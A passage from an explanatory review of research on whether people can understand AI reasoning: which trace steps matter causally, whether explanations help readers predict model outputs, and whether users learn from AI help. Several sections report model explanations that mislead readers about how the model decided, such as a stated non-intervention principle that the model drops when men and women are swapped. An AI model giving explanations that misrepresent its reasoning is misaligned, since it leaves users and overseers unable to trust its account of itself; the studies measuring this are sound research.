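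These figures come from a measure called advantage, which is the probability of reaching the final answer just after the model writes a step, minus the probability just before. Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 continuations, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points. Few steps met this threshold, including only about 2% in their main set of traces, which came from a small Qwen3 model with its long-form thinking switched off.

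A step can have almost no advantage even when a reader would be right to call it important to the argument. In the coat trace, the argument depends on "20% of 50 is 10", but a competent model would write that line, or one like it, nearly every time. Its appearance therefore changes nothing, and its advantage is about zero. Du and colleagues accept this as a consequence of their definition.

Levy and colleagues ran the deletion test on GSM8K, a set of school problems that both of their models solved without a mistake. Du and colleagues, whose datasets also included GSM8K, found that responses to easier problems were less likely to contain any consequential step, whereas responses to the hardest competition problems almost always had at least one. Du's models were smaller, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of the dependencies Levy's participants had to find concerned how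 the model phrased its working and had little effect on the answer.

Du and colleagues tested language models rather than people. They had four models read the traces and rate how consequential each step was, then trained versions of the same models for the task. Without training, even the best model did poorly. The trained versions did well only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. On those traces, of the 0.5% of steps that each of the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential, which is about as high as measurement noise allows. On traces that ended in a right answer, the figure was 8% to 16%, well above the 2% expected from random picking but far below the 72% that noise would allow.

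The language models may have succeeded on wrong answers partly by picking the sentence that announces the answer, which is easy to spot and often the consequential one in those traces. Their failure to find the important steps elsewhere doesn't prove that a person would fail, but it makes it less likely that Levy's participants just needed more practice. The models learned from thousands of labelled examples and still missed most of the important steps in correct solutions.

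### Links that readers can see

People are much better at judging another sense of "led to", in which a premise supports a conclusion, a plan introduces the calculation that carries it out, or a correction refers back to a mistake. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 types of these links and tests whether people can identify them consistently. Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two working separately on each trace. Their agreement on which steps were linked, and how, was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

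These were experts applying a scheme they had helped to write, so untrained users would no doubt agree less. Lim and colleagues, for instance, found low agreement among their participants about which step of a trace was key. But the result shows that traces have a structure that careful readers can recover from the text.

Lee and colleagues then compared this structure with measured influence. They had language models annotate another 1,260 traces and used the method from *Thought Anchors* to calculate attention-masking scores for two of the models that had written the traces. The scores predicted the links in the text poorly, doing no better than a rule that connects each step to the ones just before it. The researchers also checked 30 pairs of steps that had very high masking scores but no annotated link. About a quarter were annotation errors. In the rest, the steps were unconnected in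 the text or only distantly connected.

The masking scores are a shaky standard, so this is weaker support for Levy and colleagues than it looks. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a sentence gives the model input unlike anything it normally processes, and their masking scores agreed only weakly with their resampling results. The mismatch could mean that the visible structure reveals little about what the model did, or that masking is a poor way to find out. Comparing links of this kind with resampling on the same traces would help settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

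The visible links still help readers follow the argument. In traces from the three reasoning models in the study, 79.6% of the incorrect steps did not connect to any answer, usually because the model had abandoned that approach or corrected itself. Another 6.0% connected to a correct answer, and only 14.4% connected to a wrong one. A reader who finds a mistake halfway through a trace therefore needs to check whether any later step relies on it before rejecting the result.

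The links a reader sees between steps are sometimes the causal ones. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models lists of made-up facts, in the form "The r of X is Y", and questions that required chaining two to six of them together. The models had to write down each intermediate result. A reader would assume that each result feeds into the next, and the researchers tested this in two ways. They replaced a result in the text with a different made-up name and let the model continue. They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that point with those from a run in which it had written the other name. In both cases, they could predict what the final answer should become if the model was using the step.

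With the larger, 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and replacing the activations did so 76.9% of the time. The natural reading of these traces was therefore mostly right, probably because each line contained a result that the model needed and had not written anywhere else. But in the sprint trace, the line about the 60 metres only repeated the question.

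The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was less dependable. Replacing the activations gave the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases when the chain had two links but only 29.7% when it had six, although the model wrote out its steps in the same format both times.

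## Can readers predict what the model will do in a new case?

A reader who cannot tell which sentence of a trace led to which may still learn enough from it to predict the model's next answer. For many purposes that would be enough. A loan officer wants to know whether the program will refuse the next applicant, and a shopper wants to know whether a chatbot that priced one coat correctly will misprice the next. Predictions are also easy to score by comparing them with the model's actual output.

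### How the tests work

In forward simulation, a reader studies some of the model's past answers and then predicts its output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with the model's answer and predicts the answer to an edited version of that input. In a counterfactual test for the coat, the reader would see the price of £50, the discounts of 20% and 10%, and the answer £36. The reader would then predict the model's answer if the second discount rose to 20%. The model will answer £32 if it applies the discounts in turn, or £30 if it adds them.

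Readers can often guess right without any help, so researchers measure the gain from explanations:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose readers get 26 of 40 predictions right without explanations and 30 of 40 with them. Their accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, a gain of ten percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of four answers, so a real study needs more predictions.

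Asking readers to predict a model's answer doesn't test their understanding if the explanation contains that answer. For example, if they have to predict the model's answer for the price of an £80 coat with 25% and then 20% off, and the trace ends "60 less 12 is 48", they only need to copy the last number. Feature attributions can also reveal the answer, since some methods show the model's predicted probability beside the scores. Researchers avoid this by explaining one set of cases and testing readers on another.

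Readers who can solve the problem themselves will predict a good model's answers without its explanation, so careful studies include as many of the model's wrong answers as its right ones. On a yes-or-no task, a reader who always predicts the correct answer then scores 50%, no better than guessing.

### Feature attributions and other early tools

The first study to take all these precautions was on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used one neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that used census records to say whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some background in computing or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions. Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

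- LIME approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum, and lists the features that matter most with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model very probably gives the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar of a set of typical cases that the model has learned.
- The decision boundary method changes the input one step at a time until the output flips.
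- The composite method combines the other four.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

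Only two results showed a clear benefit. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.25 percentage points, from an average baseline of about 71%, and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, from about 63%. No method clearly helped with film reviews, and the composite method had almost no effect on the census records (0.33 points), although it gave students the most information. Even the two clear results are somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance. The margins of error were also wide, roughly nine points either way, so some of the other methods may have helped by amounts the study was too small to detect.

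One of the failures shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for prediction. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced several words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", and the model rated it as negative. Anchor had explained the original rating with the rule that a sentence containing "bittersweet" is positive. The rule may well have been reliable, but students couldn't use it to predict the output once the word was gone. Across all the methods, seven of 13 predictions for this sentence were right.

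Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next answer right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated on both datasets, so a developer who chose a display by asking users which one they found informative could easily have picked one that didn't help them.

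Another approach is to show people the model itself, in a form simple enough to meet Lipton's definition of simulatability. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a model with either two or eight features. Some participants could see how the model worked, and others saw only its predictions. The second of the two experiments had 750 participants, including a group with no model. In both experiments, people were better at predicting the model's output when it used only two features and they could see how it worked.

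But people who could see the model's workings were no better at noticing when it made a large mistake. For one apartment, their estimates were worse than those of people who saw only its predictions, in both experiments. So being able to predict a model's output doesn't lead people to check whether that output makes sense.

For image models, a feature attribution is usually a heat map over the picture. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested such methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that how much a method helped varied widely between scenarios. The results suggest that people may need different sources of information, not just better heat maps. Like Hase and Bansal's results, they are a reason not to assume that a method that helps with one kind of data will help with another.

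### Explanations in the model's own words

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which may express a general rule that a list of weights cannot. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the counterfactual test to such explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is false, but if the model does say that penguins can fly, the explanation is still a good guide to the model's answers.

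An explanation can be true and still lead readers to predict the model's next answer wrongly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes, and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

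Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two measures, precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions that the model answers as the explanation led readers to expect, counting only questions to which the explanation implies an answer. If a model writes ten related questions, the explanation implies an answer to six, and the model answers five of those as expected, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality measures how varied those six questions are, and equals one minus their average similarity. For example, an explanation that mentions only pork applies to a narrower range of questions than one about meat in general.

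On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. As a check on the measure, a model was forced to justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Chains of thought did little better than post-hoc explanations. Precision was unrelated to plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the model's behavior easier to predict.

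The study had no condition without explanations, so its figures cannot show whether explanations improved predictions. A reader who saw only GPT-4's answer about the BLT might also have expected it to say that pork belly was hard to find. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared predictions made with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers were all students, and most used language models frequently. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

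Readers' average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The paper concludes that explanations help people anticipate the model, but the gain in accuracy is about 14 more right answers in 700, and with 28 volunteers it could easily be chance.

The result also depended on how the researchers had written the follow-up. They used seven methods, and four of them appear below.

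| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Reverses an assumption in the original question | 36% | 40% |

In the last row, people did worse than chance, with or without the explanation. The researchers had designed those questions to reverse the original answer, and many volunteers probably expected GPT-4 to give the same answer again. People would seem unable to predict GPT-4 at all in a study that used only such questions, but would seem to do it easily in one that only changed "all" to "some".

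The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but could mislead when they included a persuasive detail unrelated to GPT-4's next answer. One volunteer noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs in its explanation, and inferred that it would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

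### Language models in place of readers

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so most recent work uses a language model as the reader. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini tried to predict classifiers' outputs in 24,560 experimental settings, at a total cost of about seven dollars. Earlier, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trained a small model to make the predictions and reproduced some of Hase and Bansal's findings. Chen, Johnson and colleagues meant the method to help choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests, partly because the trained model doesn't share people's cognitive biases.

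*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used this approach to compare feature attributions with models' own explanations. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. For the attributions, the researchers measured which parts of the passage had most influenced the first answer and put them into a sentence. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

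| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in full | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought seem to reveal far more about a model than post-hoc explanations do, perhaps mainly because they supply facts that GPT-5-mini needs to answer the second question itself. The prompts printed in the paper give it the questions and the first answer but not the passage. Quoted sentences may have helped in the same way. For instance, one quoted sentence mentions that Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heat loss in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewritten version keeps only the patent, so it would not help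 with a question about the invention.

Other results in the paper fit this reading. For Llama, even a sentence picked at random from the passage produced a gain of about 4.5 points. Llama's chain of thought also raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and less from information specific to the model. A human user who can see the passage might gain much less.

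*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models' own explanations help with prediction. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. They searched real datasets for pairs of records that differed in at most two features, so the new case was always realistic, whereas most earlier studies made up new cases by editing questions. Five language models then tried to predict each model's answers, with and without its explanations, for 7,000 pairs.

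All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains between 3.8 and 10.8 points. A gain of this size is worth more when there is less room to improve, so the researchers also report a normalised version:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the earlier example, with 26 and then 30 right out of 40, this is 0.10 / 0.35, so the explanations removed about 29% of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Results were similar when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

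Mayne and colleagues also checked whether the explanations gave only general information about the task, by replacing a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful, even when the other model was stronger, so the explanations did contain information about the particular model. They take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. A more modest interpretation is that a model's answers and explanations tend to agree because they come from the same training, whether or not the model has any access to its own workings.

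Explanations misled every predictor in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. When the models guessed people's incomes, though, misleading explanations were no more common if the two records differed in sex, race or age, but about 1.4 times as common if they differed in education. The researchers suspect that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features, and that concealment of bias is not the main cause.

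Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer from each model for each input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' own explanations, partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. If GPT-5.2 would swerve in six runs out of ten, a reader can't tell from a single run whether its explanation was misleading or the model was inconsistent. But this randomness would tend to hide a gain, so it doesn't explain the one Mayne and colleagues found.

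### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

A language model that stands in for a reader may not use the explanation at all. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments, using four small language models as simulators to predict the outputs of classifiers that sorted short texts, for example biographies by profession. The classifiers had misclassified half of the test cases, so a simulator that always named the true category would score 50%.

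Simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both models. Explanations usually did little to improve these scores. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that category. The average score was 71.2% with either method. Telling the simulators explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

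ConSim had replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" to keep a simulator from answering from general knowledge. Poché and colleagues showed that this brings back the problem of explanations that give away the answer. They wrote a dummy explanation that revealed which profession each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked, and it scored higher than all the real methods.

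A simulator that picks up leaked answers makes explanations look more useful than they are. Bypassing explanations has the opposite effect, so it can't account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. Their predictors included larger models than those in the September study, which used none above 15 billion parameters and switched off reasoning. Poché and colleagues do not claim that simulators never use explanations, and they found the clearest gains on their hardest task, distinguishing similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

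It is less clear whether a language model's gains are a good guide to people's. In their 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the readers' agreement was only moderate. In the study with 28 volunteers, the language model and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

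The gains in that study also differed widely, with explanations raising accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two for people. Much of this gap comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one condition, chains of thought from GPT-4 raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. But GPT-3.5 also guessed in 91.4% of cases instead of 56.6%, and its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. As with the volunteers, the explanations affected willingness to commit to an answer much more than the quality of the answers.

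### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Even a large improvement in human readers' predictions would not prove that they knew what caused the model's answers. When the model was following a friend's guess of £35, a reader who concluded from the trace that it adds discounts together would still predict every price correctly, as long as the friend kept making guesses that way too.

The value of a prediction test therefore depends on which cases it includes. GPT-5.2's stated principle about not taking active measures might have predicted its choices well if the dilemmas had never swapped the men and the women. One advantage of the realistic pairs that Mayne and colleagues used is that they can vary features an experimenter would not have thought to test. But a pair of records that differ in only two features can still fail to rule out many rival explanations.

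A wrong prediction doesn't prove that the explanation was false. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model gives the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader would then predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use them. But if the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer no, which is consistent with its explanation.

Some differences in reasoning never affect the output. One model might take 20% off the price and then 10% off the result, while another multiplies the price by 0.72. They would give the same answer for any price, so a reader could predict either model's answers perfectly without knowing which method it used. To find out, a researcher would have to interfere with the calculation, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did when they changed an intermediate result and checked whether the final answer changed.

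## Can people do the reasoning on their own afterwards?

Someone can predict that a calculator will get a long division right without being able to do the division themselves. A stricter test of reconstruction therefore takes the AI system away and gives the person a similar problem to solve, such as finding the single discount equivalent to the two discounts on the coat.

### What the test needs

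The test problems have to be new, because a person who has just read "£36" may remember it. The experiment also needs a comparison group that spends the same time on the task without the AI system, since some people can already work out discounts and others will learn from practice alone. A delay before the test is useful because people can remember a procedure for a few minutes and then forget it. The experiments on meals, school mathematics and programming described below all tested people in the same session, so they show little about whether the learning lasts.

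It is hard to make study participants work without help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, compared programmers who learned a new software library with and without an AI assistant. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could watch screen recordings. These showed participants scrolling through the quiz to work out answers from the code in other questions, so the researchers split it across several pages.

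How well people perform with the system can't replace a test without it, and may even suggest the opposite of what that test would show. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey, and the trial covered four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

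In each session, students first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with prompts designed with teachers' input to protect learning. The control group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without any resources.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, which students took on their own, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but students who had used it still did no better than the control group. The practice grades therefore overstated how much mathematics students had learned with either tool.

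Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower exam grades to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. But the experiment compared tools, not ways of reading an explanation. Some students may have studied every step while others copied the last line, and the average grades don't separate the two groups.

### The same explanation with and without an answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) isolated the effect of the explanation more cleanly. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. For each of eight facts, participants answered three questions about different pairs of meals. The first measured what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

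The help came from a "Meal Assistant", which the researchers presented as an experimental computer system. They simulated it and made it always right, although they told participants that it was right most of the time. They tried three designs, each in a separate experiment with more than 200 people:

- a recommended meal with an explanation;
- the same recommendation and explanation, shown after participants had made their own choice, which they could then change;
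- an explanation without a recommendation, so that participants had to work out which meal it favoured.

Every participant also answered some questions without the assistant. After some of these, they learned only whether their choice was right. After others, they also saw the explanation, in the same wording the assistant used.

The researchers measured learning as a normalised gain, like the one Mayne and colleagues used for predictions, in accuracy between the first and third questions. If accuracy fell, they divided the drop by the starting accuracy instead. They calculated immediate benefit the same way from the first and second questions.

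| Help on the second question | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning from explanation as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three designs helped people choose correctly while they were using the assistant. But only people who saw the explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than people who were told just "Correct" or "Not quite". The researchers repeated this third experiment with new participants and reached the same conclusions.

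The result fits Alison Hills's account of understanding. When participants saw only the fact about avocados, they had to draw the conclusion from that reason themselves, which is one of the abilities she lists. They could skip this step when the recommendation was on the screen. The later question required the same step with different meals.

This can't be the whole reason, because participants who got the explanation as feedback also knew the answer by the time they read it, yet they learned about as much as those who saw the explanation alone. Having to choose first doesn't explain their learning either, since people in the second design also chose first and learned nothing extra. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their own performance than to optional advice, or may take the same information more seriously from human experts than from an AI.

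There are other reasons for caution. In the display with the explanation alone, green arrows pointed to the explanation, while arrows in the other assistant displays pointed to the recommended answer. The benefit was also uneven. With the explanation alone, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.388 for learning, compared with 0.255 for those who enjoy it less. Each explanation was also a single fact, which is much easier to apply to a new case than a chain of calculations.

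Longer explanations from a language model can also leave people better at solving problems. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised one of four areas of mathematics. Those who got worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, a significant gain, while those who got no help improved by 1.85%. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant. These were worked solutions for people practising mathematics, which may explain why they helped people learn when a recommendation with a reason attached did not.

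### Programmers learning a new library

People at work often want to both finish a task and learn from it. Shen and Tamkin's main study examined this situation with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

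The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. (The paper describes this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with the assistant completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without the assistant made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. The gap was smallest on questions about what a piece of code does, perhaps because both groups had read code.

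A lack of explanations doesn't account for the lower scores. Of the 25 people in the assistant group whose screen recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code 79 to 51. How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
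|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

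The two people in the top row pasted in code the assistant had written, as did the people who delegated everything, but only the two in the top row then went back and questioned it. People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code did worst and were also the slowest, so effort and time alone didn't produce learning.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked conceptual questions may already have been stronger programmers. The best score comes from only two people. The table's scores average about 51%, which implies that the group without AI scored roughly two-thirds. People who asked for explanations or conceptual help therefore scored about as well as they might have without the assistant, and only the pair in the top row did clearly better.

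Participants got a flat fee of $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which may also have encouraged delegation. The quiz left out code writing to avoid penalising syntax errors, so it tested participants' understanding of the library more than their ability to redo the tasks unaided.

### Planning with a model and then working alone

In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger models teach people more. The 118 participants first discussed with an AI model how to solve a problem, and then had to implement a solution without it.

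People generally did better after working with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but the relationship was inconsistent and not proportional, with some marked outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers would have to work on knowledge transfer directly, because better problem-solving doesn't reliably improve it. The design is stricter than letting people keep the model open, but easier than the coat test, because people implemented a solution to the problem they had just discussed. Someone could follow a remembered plan without being able to make one for the next problem.

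As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people who read traces from reasoning models can then solve new problems without the traces. Related experiments have used language models as the readers. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models that received another model's complete trace came close to that model's own accuracy. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3.63 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave parts of traces from 12 open-weight models to two much smaller models, which then tried to finish the problems.

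These experiments measure how useful a trace is to a reader who can still see it, as if a person were solving the coat problem with the model's working still on the screen. A complete trace may also contain the answer or the last step before it. Language models can process thousands of words of false starts without getting tired, whereas the people who rated DeepSeek R1's traces for Bhambri and colleagues found them very demanding.

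### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The strongest evidence that people can learn something new from an AI system and use it themselves comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself rather than studying human games, and it plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas inside the program that human players didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

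The researchers began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position they could compare the line it preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that could account for the preference. In mathematical terms, they solved for a vector v:

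minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. The condition means that the pattern v is at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the pattern as simple as possible. Schut and colleagues call such a vector a concept.

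Most of these concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, and kept the concept only if this version had rarely found the right moves before training and then improved on other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next, they dropped any concept that a combination of patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced no better than patterns from human games did, because it was probably already familiar to people. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

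The grandmasters went through three phases, with three or four concepts each:

1. They tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept.
2. They studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They tried to find the best move in new positions for the same concepts, without AlphaZero's lines.

The researchers never named or described the concepts. In one position, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it tempts Black to drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king and lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later, although the detour seems to waste a move. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

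| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 positions to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but the usual calculation from these counts gives at least 0.3. At 0.3 the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

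Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Its main weakness is that it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, random positions helped much less than positions chosen for a concept. Without a comparison group, some of the grandmasters' improvement could have come from expecting surprising answers, or from easier positions in the final phase. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that the first is less likely because players at this level already look for surprising moves.

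The method differs from displaying a rationale in almost every respect. A chatbot explains once, in words, whichever answer the user asked for. The researchers searched for ideas that a learner could pick up, discarded nearly all of them, and grouped several examples of each one they kept. The grandmasters had to commit to a move before they saw AlphaZero's, and they could draw on decades of expertise to see what the examples had in common. Most users of AI systems lack that expertise and have no one to choose examples for them.

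### A valid method or the model's own

A person who solves the next problem has learned a method that works, but the model may have used a different one. In their experiments, Gajos and Mamykina simulated the Meal Assistant without a model, and people still learned about avocados. Similarly, a child could learn to add six-digit numbers from GPT-3.5's written steps, although Bao and colleagues found that those steps had little effect on GPT-3.5's answers. This may be enough for a student or programmer who wants to learn about mathematics or Trio, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how the model will behave.

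People can also recover the model's method without learning a valid one, like a shopper who copies a model that adds successive discounts.

An experiment could separate the two by using problems where the valid method and the model's method give different answers, and asking people for both the right answer and the model's answer. Bastani, Gajos and Shen and their colleagues asked only for the right answer.

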